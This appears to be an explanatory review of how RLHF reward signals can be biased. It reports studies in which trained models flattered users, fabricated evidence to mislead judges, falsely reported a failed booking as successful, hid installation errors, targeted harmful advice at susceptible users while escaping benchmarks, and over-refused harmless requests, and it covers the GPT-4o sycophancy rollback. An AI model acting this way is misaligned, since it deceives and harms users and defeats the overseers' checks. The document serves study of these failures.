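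This bias favours whichever opinion the user holds. Raters might prefer a reply that supports a tax when the user supports it, and one that opposes the tax when the user opposes it. So including both sides of each issue in the dataset would not cancel the bias, and could teach the reward model that agreeing with the user is good in general.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters behave this way. Raters may like replies that seem supportive, or they may share the user's misconception and choose the reply they believe is true. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be stronger when the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did when comparing assistants. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

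### How often do reward models favour false agreement?

To measure the bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to endorse the user's position in half and correct it in the rest. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

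Agreeing replies had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and corrections scored higher on the rest. The proportion of prompts where agreement scored higher was slightly larger for objections than for suggestions, and was similar for all three reward models.

The researchers then used a reward model to choose the best of n replies from a separate policy. As n grew, agreement with the user's mistake increased on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers also compared a supervised model with the same model after PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic overall. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that increases on a minority of prompts can outweigh decreases on the rest.

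These experiments involved no human raters, so they don't show that raters' preferences caused the reward models to favour agreement. The instructions may have made the agreeing replies more encouraging as well as more compliant, and the experiments did not control for length or sentiment. Reward models respond to both, so differences in length or sentiment could explain some of the apparent bias towards agreement. Many developers use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

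### A penalty on false agreement

From the same theory, Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Whenever w_A is larger than w_C, it subtracts

λ = β · log(w_A / w_C)

from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. Otherwise it subtracts nothing. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting one, the corrected reward produces the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution, so it interferes as little as possible with whatever else training has taught. In the tram example, the deduction is 0.25 points at β = 0.25 and 0.70 at β = 0.1, and either one holds agreement at 20%. Calculating λ for every prompt would be expensive, so the paper also derives a version with a single penalty, which holds the average rate of agreement at its starting level.

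Shapira and colleagues prove these results but do not test the correction in experiments. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. That supports the general approach, but no one has yet tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

The correction requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a reply endorses a belief only through its framing. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's errors, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty applies only to false beliefs, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for quiz questions with recorded answers, but much harder for questions that raters cannot answer reliably.

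In the tram example, even with a perfect detector, the policy would endorse the false belief much more persuasively than before, though no more often. The deduction is the same for every agreeing reply, so it limits how often the policy agrees but doesn't change which agreeing replies score highest. At β = 0.25, warm and fluent replies would rise from 5% of all agreeing replies to 99%.

### Raters under strain

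Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress also biases raters, because people who work under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer replies that open with emotional acknowledgement, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice.

Nobody has shown that strain on raters leads models to favour validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who view large amounts of disturbing material with little support. Much less is known about people who rank chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore make two testable predictions. Raters who have seen more distressing content should prefer validating replies more strongly, and models trained on their ratings should show this preference mainly in conversations about distress or loneliness. If raters just liked warmth in general, models would be more validating on every kind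 of prompt.

Testing the prediction about exposure requires companies' records of individual raters, but the proposed audit needs only access to a model. It uses 200 prompts, split equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety requests, and takes measurements including how early a reply validates the user and how often replies validate rather than redirect. A planned pilot would apply it to three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o supplied some of Tülu 3's preference ratings, so the pilot might also detect a style that passes from one model to another. But finding the predicted style would not show that strained raters caused it, because developers may have chosen a warm manner deliberately.

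### When length or agreement is what people want

A preference is a bias only if it departs from the intended goal. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative, and someone asking for technical help may want worked examples. But one of their experiments suggests that most of the extra length on WebGPT was not useful. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average output from 230 tokens to 128, yet the simulated judges still preferred the shorter outputs 49% of the time. These judges were suspected of favouring length, so they should have preferred the longer outputs more often if the extra hundred tokens had contained much of value.

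Agreement is harder to classify, because a model can agree with a user without clearly endorsing a false belief. For example, one prompt in Shapira and colleagues' experiments asks for the model's favourite colour and adds that the user thinks the answer is blue.

A user's objection can also be good evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model's answers are right 80% of the time, and users object to 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12), or 40%, so the model should reconsider. But in Sharma and colleagues' test, the objection came whether or not the answer was right, so it was not evidence of an error. Backing down could therefore be sensible with real users even though it looks foolish in such a test.

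The 2026 measurements count against this defence. If an answer had a 98% chance of being right, the same objection would lower that chance only to 89%, so the model should keep the answer. A model that treated objections as evidence would therefore abandon firmly held answers less often than loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues found that most models after the base stage abandoned both equally often when an objection named an alternative.

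Little is known about what users themselves consider sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that current studies do not examine how people perceive it. This gap matters for tests of feedback. Sharma and colleagues showed that assistants praised the same poem or argument more when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. The text was no better, so a higher assessment would be an error. But a beginner may reasonably want gentler wording than an editor would, and a test that records only whether the feedback became more positive cannot distinguish gentler wording from false praise.

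## Can training on ratings teach a model to make wrong answers look right?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in which the hand seemed closer to success. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand ended up between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

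From a single camera angle, a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it, so the reward model may well have predicted the person's choices correctly. The mistake was in U − H, the rater's error, and more comparisons from the same angle would only have reinforced it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth.

The hand began with random movements, and training reinforced whatever looked right to the person watching, so it could learn this trick without any concept of cameras or people.

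A false grasp is easy to detect because the simulator records the actual positions of the hand and the ball. To test whether language models learn anything similar, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer but the raters have to work it out.

### Tasks with known answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, the model answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. For each question, several people working without a time limit had already established the correct answer. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

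The researchers trained Llama 2 on the questions and DeepSeek Coder on the programming problems. Both models have 7 billion parameters. They trained Llama 2 separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' comparisons of chatbots' replies on the website Chatbot Arena.

For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, against 0.49 for true correctness. The verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

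New judges then assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
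|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. For the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses this result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. The last column of the table covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

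An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, although the researchers counted unsure judges as rejecting the answer, which adds errors when the answer is correct. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors, since judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The increase was also too widespread to come from a few gullible people. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of judges made more errors with the trained model.

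Before training, the model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because its argument might start in favour of answer A and end in favour of B, or cite irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent and its evidence was more convincing, though some of it was invented. Its wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that judges check for first. One of them passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

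In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself. Correctness increased, and the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less than before. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the larger rise, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### What further ratings would have hidden

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and judges approve 70% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 58.5%. Suppose training raises it to 70%.

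Approval may have risen because every answer is now right and the judges are as discerning as before, or because half the answers are still wrong and the judges now approve 70% of those too. A million more ratings would not show which explanation is correct, but an answer key would, because researchers could then count approvals of right and wrong answers separately.

Held-out ratings would not have revealed the problem either. Judges who had taken no part in training approved the outputs more often than before, so the gain generalised to new raters, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overfitting. Wen and colleagues point out that developers' own spot checks have the same weakness, because the outputs can mislead developers too.

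### How much of the effect came from the setup?

The most thorough follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on how typical the training was. It reports that the code gave neither reward model the passage during policy training, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

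The policy also received little of each passage, because the code cut it to the first 482 tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

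As in the ceiling model, optimisation improves quality only while better answers earn higher rewards. In the original setup, the reward could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and the policy could rarely produce correct ones, so the main way to score higher was to be more persuasive.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the passage from the reward model and gave the policy a truncated version. Accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. Because they defined reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, they concluded that it had disappeared. But Wen and colleagues' claim does not require accuracy to fall. If the reward rises while accuracy stays flat, wrong answers may still have become more convincing, and only human judges could determine whether they had.

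*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the review, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many training systems shorten long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This is reasonable to study, but the original paper called its pipeline standard without mentioning either restriction, and developers who noticed these restrictions would normally remove them. The paper's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

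The results remain good evidence of what can happen when feedback is saturated. The judges were real people who had the passage, and they accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The review did not repeat this human study, and it retested only one of the three setups. In the control experiment, correctness improved when the researchers rewarded it directly, presumably with the same shortened passages, which complicates the review's claim that the policy could not learn to be right.

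These criticisms apply less to the programming result. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the reviewers would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. The main reservation is that the programming reward was the researchers' imitation of how people judge, rather than a model of actual ratings.

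### Feedback from simulated users

The reviewers did not dispute the general risk, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had already studied it in a different setting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, instead of ratings from paid raters.

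The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which had already received safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. There was no separate reward model to mispredict the ratings, so the harm came mainly from the ratings themselves.

In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather. In other scenarios it learned to encourage drug use or theft by users who wanted to hear this, to play down the risks of a harmful choice, and to agree with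 extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations that resemble therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward sound advice and a small minority reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to give them that encouragement while treating the others appropriately.

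Such a small group can matter because the model can give different users different replies. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and all other users do the reverse. Always giving sound advice earns 0.98 points on average, and always encouraging earns 0.02. A model that can tell the groups apart earns the full 1 point. Compared with always giving sound advice, targeting adds only 0.02 points to the average, but it adds a full point in every conversation with a susceptible user. The exact solution for the optimal policy compares rewards separately for each prompt, so it does not depend on the share of users who send that prompt. In practice the share still matters, since a very rare group provides few examples to learn from.

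A model has less scope to do this with paid raters, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. It can exploit only errors that are common across the pool, and one rater's peculiar taste acts as random error. If the conversation reveals who is giving the rating, the model can exploit that person's taste as well.

Targeting is also hard to detect. If 2% of users were susceptible and the model harmed all of them, a random sample of 50 conversations would still include none of them 36% of the time. Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original.

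Their safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, and the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead. Like the ratings, the filter was imperfect, and it was less likely to catch subtle discouragement.

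The main limitation is that no real users took part. The researchers instructed one language model to play users who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and another to rate replies as those users would. They report that targeting also occurred without explicit descriptions of gullibility. They argue that the simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority, but it must also accurately reproduce how that minority writes and rates replies. Real people might rate less consistently or show their susceptibility less clearly. In the scenario about harmful choices, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, which the researchers call unrealistic. The study therefore shows the effect of optimising for this kind of feedback, but not how common the feedback is.

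### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of cases like these, where the robot's evaluator could not see behind the hand and the booking customer could not see the error. The theory assumes that raters want the right things, give unlimited feedback and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Their only limitation is that they see just part of what happened and have to guess the rest.

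In the notation used so far, U is the true value of what the policy did, and H is the value that raters expect, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest. The theory splits raters' errors by direction:

- Overestimation is H − U when raters think the outcome is better than it is, and zero otherwise.
- Underestimation is U − H when they think it is worse than it is, and zero otherwise.

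Averaging these over everything a policy does gives two measures, which Lang and colleagues use to define two failures. Both compare the trained policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that average overestimation is higher than under the reference policy, and so is the average rating.
- Overjustification means that average underestimation is lower than under the reference policy, but so is the true value. The policy spends too much on proving that it did well.

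Lang and colleagues proved that if RLHF leads to a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not earn the highest rating, at least one of these failures must occur. They assume that the same events always look the same to raters. The proof rests on an identity:

average H − average U = average overestimation − average underestimation

The trained policy has a higher average H and a lower average U than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

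In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log. With numbers invented here, a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failed one −4, and doing nothing 0. The assistant can suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user does not know that anything needs repair. Attempts succeed half the time, and a success always shows in the log.

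A blank log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If raters put the chance of a hidden failure at one in three, they value a blank log at −2.

| What the assistant does | True value U | Raters' estimate H |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −2 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. Half its attempts end in a hidden failure that raters overvalue by 4 points, so average overestimation rises from 0 to 2. The rating also rises, from 1 to 2, and this joint rise is called deceptive inflation. Meanwhile, the true value falls from 1 to 0. If raters believed that a blank log hid a failure more than two-thirds of the time, showing errors would earn the higher rating.

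Suspicious raters can cause the other failure, overjustification, in which the assistant makes its work worse in order to prove that it succeeded. For example, suppose a second program always installs successfully, again worth 6 points, but normally leaves the log blank. The assistant can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but floods the user with text and lowers the value to 5. Raters who think a blank log means success only half the time value a blank log at 3, so they prefer the detailed one. Average underestimation then falls from 3 to 0, but the true value falls from 6 to 5.

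More trusting raters would not solve this. If they believed a blank log meant success 90% of the time, they would value it at 5.4 and stop rewarding the clutter. But an assistant that did nothing would also leave a blank log and get 5.4. In Lang and colleagues' version, where the installation can fail, the policy skips the installation altogether if raters are trusting enough.

Raters who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would make no error on average. For example, if they knew that the assistant hid its failures, they would no longer treat a blank log as a sign of success. The theory assumes that raters lack this knowledge.

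Training could also take the raters' limited view into account. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, Lang and colleagues gave the learning system a correct description of what raters believed. It then found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one success to luck. But some information never reaches the ratings. In the example with suppressed errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not suppression was switched on, so no number of comparisons can show how raters would value the two cases separately.

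### Selection and intent

A policy can learn to mislead raters without intending to. The theory of partial observation requires only that training favour whatever earns the highest rating, so Lang and colleagues define deception without mentioning intent, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The robot hand would meet this definition. When Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour "unintended", they mean that developers did not intend it, which leaves open whether the model did.

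Whether a wrong answer counts as a lie depends partly on what the model knows. The question-answering model had usually seen too little of the passage to know the right answer, so its invented evidence was closer to bluffing than to lying. The booking assistant had received the error message and still reported success. That looks more like a lie, but the model could earn the same ratings by learning to announce success after every attempt, without representing what the customer believes.

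Wen and colleagues tested their model with a detector that reads internal activations. The detector had been almost perfect at recognising sabotaged code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on theirs. Their model may have had no internal signal that its output was wrong, or the signal may have taken a form that the detector could not pick up.

Williams and colleagues asked one of their trained models to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for their own good. This does not establish intent, because the researchers had not trained the model with such reasoning, and they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its replies. The model may instead have been justifying behaviour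 that training had already made likely.

The comparison of otherwise identical users is more informative, because the model gave different advice when only the user's described character changed. It was therefore using information about who would judge the reply. The harmful behaviour also spread to related scenarios outside its training, which suggests the model had not just memorised replies. A general habit of encouraging people who seem dependent would explain both findings, and so would a deliberate attempt to work out what each person will reward.

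## Has this happened in deployed systems?

Williams and colleagues trained their models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings from real users. It began withdrawing the update four days later. The update is probably the best-documented case of a released model that learned to please people at their own expense, but the explanation of what went wrong comes from OpenAI, which gave no figures from its tests.

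### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning against several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update made several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward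 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless individually could be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points above. The starting policy flatters 20% of the time, the penalty strength β is 0.1, and the weights on the two signals add up to 1. Two separate changes to training each raise the weight on the thumbs signal by 0.15.

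| Training | Weight on thumbs signal | Flattering reply's lead | Probability of flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2% |
| Either change alone | 0.35 | −0.125 | 7% |
| Both changes | 0.5 | +0.25 | 75% |

A developer who tested each change separately would find that the model flattered less than the starting policy. The problem appears only when the combined weight passes 0.4, where the two signals cancel.

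OpenAI changed the reward itself, whereas in laboratory experiments on over-optimisation, researchers keep optimising a policy against one fixed reward. The episode is therefore evidence of what biased feedback can do, but it provides little evidence of where a turning point lies.

### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and launched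 the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model.

The A/B test is the main reason to suspect rater bias rather than overfitting. Presumably most of its users had not supplied the training ratings, so overfitting or distribution shift would have given them no particular reason to like the model. But they approved of it, while people who knew the intended behaviour well had doubts.

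This evidence would be stronger with figures. A small test can come out well by chance, and "slightly off" is a vague complaint. The good results on automated evaluations are almost no evidence either way, because those evaluations did not measure sycophancy.

Users did notice the general problem, and their feedback after launch contributed to OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model. The weakness may have been in how OpenAI asked for feedback. A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one reply, and only from people who choose to click. Praise that is pleasant once may become irritating or harmful over a week of conversations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The thumbs signal captured a version of H that was further from U than a slower judgement would have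 been.

### Which causes remain unproven

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its accounts describes the obvious experiment of repeating the training without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappears.

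Lambert is more definite in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, where he writes that the feedback signal overpowered the primary rewards. He suggests, as an intuition, that reinforcement learning tends to optimise whichever objective is easiest to move. That idea fits the example above, where the thumbs signal changed only in weight.

We also don't know how accurately the thumbs signal predicted users' reactions. Users may have liked agreement only mildly, and the signal may have exaggerated that preference. If so, part of the flattery came from H − R, the error in predicting ratings. The A/B test shows only that users liked the result overall, and they might have liked a less flattering version more.

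After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Yao and colleagues found sycophancy in newer open models too.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

When Meta launched Llama 4 the same month, it deliberately tuned a model to appeal to voters on Chatbot Arena, whereas OpenAI had not set out to make GPT-4o flattering. Chatbot Arena is a public website, run by LMArena, where anyone can enter a prompt and vote between answers from two anonymous models. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank models from these votes. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it in second place, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download.

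LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

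heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the name of Meta's entry included the word "Experimental". Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Training on test sets would have been a familiar form of overfitting, but it is not needed to explain the leaderboard result, because the experimental model won votes on prompts that voters wrote themselves.

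The fall from 2nd to 32nd doesn't show how much voters overrated the model, because the two versions were different models. The Decoder also notes that score differences between neighbouring models were often marginal, so a modest change in score can move a model many places. The released version was not a bad model for its time. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, it ranked 15th of the 101 models on Epoch's capability index when it came out. The case shows that a developer could gain many places by tuning for voters, and that some of what voters rewarded was visible on the surface.

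### Picking the luckiest score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private models that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Developers could test several variants and publish only the score of the one they chose. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

Selecting the best of many scores raises a developer's ranking even if voters are unbiased. A finite number of votes leaves some random error in every score, so the highest-scoring variant has usually been lucky as well as good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

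LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal ability. That is true, and it is also the researchers' point. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the gap between two identical models has a standard error of about 15 points, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance. A developer who reports only the higher score, 1069, still benefits from that gap.

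The main dispute is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports inconsistent gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had set arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis found that 50 tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and that fresh votes shrink this gain towards zero. On the standard Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of contests, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

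Luck alone could plausibly produce the 11-point gain that LMArena gives. The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points per score, close to what 3,000 votes should give. If the leaderboard keeps counting those 3,000 votes, the gain shrinks gradually, to 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes and 1.1 points after 27,000. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release.

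### Appeal that survives fresh votes

Variants usually differ in their appeal to voters as well as in luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose lasting appeal has a standard deviation of 10 points, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 10 points too. The best observed score will be about 28 points above the average variant's. Roughly half of that lead is luck and will disappear with fresh votes, but the other 14 points will remain however many people vote, because voters do prefer that variant.

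LMArena argues that any substantial lasting gain has to come from a better model. This follows only if voters reward nothing except quality. A variant could get the same score by reasoning better or by using more emoticons. A gain from lucky votes is like overfitting, but a gain from a taste that voters share is due to rater bias and can last.

Singh and colleagues also tested two different variants of a larger Cohere model, and these scored 1059 and 1097. The gap is about twice its standard error, so the variants probably did differ in appeal, but the researchers chose these scores to show the extremes.

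They also warn that developers with more access to Arena data can overfit to the leaderboard. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures and tested each version on 500 Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the version trained on 70% Arena data. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%.

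LMArena replied that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge rather than Chatbot Arena itself, and involved no human votes. The result also doesn't fit the textbook definition of overfitting, because the model generalised well to new prompts from the same source, which the researchers describe as held out. It had specialised in Arena-style prompts, which is a drawback only for people who want a model for other purposes.

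Some ordinary memorisation is possible on Chatbot Arena because prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 recurred word for word in January 2025. In July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena limited how often the most frequent prompts could count, which removed about 10% of votes. This reduces the benefit of memorising common prompts but does not change voters' preferences.

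### Adjusting the votes for style

LMArena had already begun to address those tastes in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

σ(s_A − s_B + g · (l_A − l_B) / (l_A + l_B))

where s is a model's adjusted score, l is the length of its answer, and g, which the votes determine, is the weight that voters give to length. Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra tokens matter a lot in a short answer and very little in a long one.

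Suppose A wins 60% of the time against B, a lead of 0.41 points on the formula's scale, and A's answers are always twice as long as B's. If g is 1, length accounts for 0.33 of those points. The remaining lead of 0.07 implies that A would win only 52% of the time if their answers were equally long.

The full version also counts headers, lists and bold text, but length mattered most. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini below most leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2025 it lowered the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth.

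That drop is small compared with the gap between the experimental and released versions, so length and formatting may explain only part of the experimental model's appeal. In a later analysis, Arena added emoji counts and had a language model label each answer's tone. Experimental Maverick fell in the ranking again, while Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

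Adjusting statistically for style can also remove real differences in quality. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answers become longer and often better, and the adjustment may treat the improvement as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call their analysis observational. Tone is also hard to separate from quality. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult. Lambert argues that style is itself part of a model's value, since good organisation makes the same facts easier to use.

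An adjustment also misses anything that nobody measured. If voters cannot tell that a fluent answer is false, counting its headers or emojis will not show that it is. The adjusted score still comes from the same votes, so the adjustment can remove the effect of measured preferences but cannot make up for what the voters didn't know.

Style control has nonetheless become normal. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it for a leaderboard that competes with Chatbot Arena. By late October 2026, Chatbot Arena itself showed the style-adjusted ranking for text by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

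### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a more doubtful case. In 2023 the chat version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program, and Claude 2.1 refused a similar request about Python. Critics blamed such refusals on "too much RLHF".

Lambert lists over-refusal among the signs of an over-optimised model but thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method. Developers' guidelines for collecting training data set how cautious the models should be, at a time when safety was one of the things RLHF could reliably influence. The system prompt also affected what a model would refuse, and many chat services now add separate filters that can intercept a request before it reaches the main model. The problem faded as developers narrowed the range of requests they wanted models to refuse.

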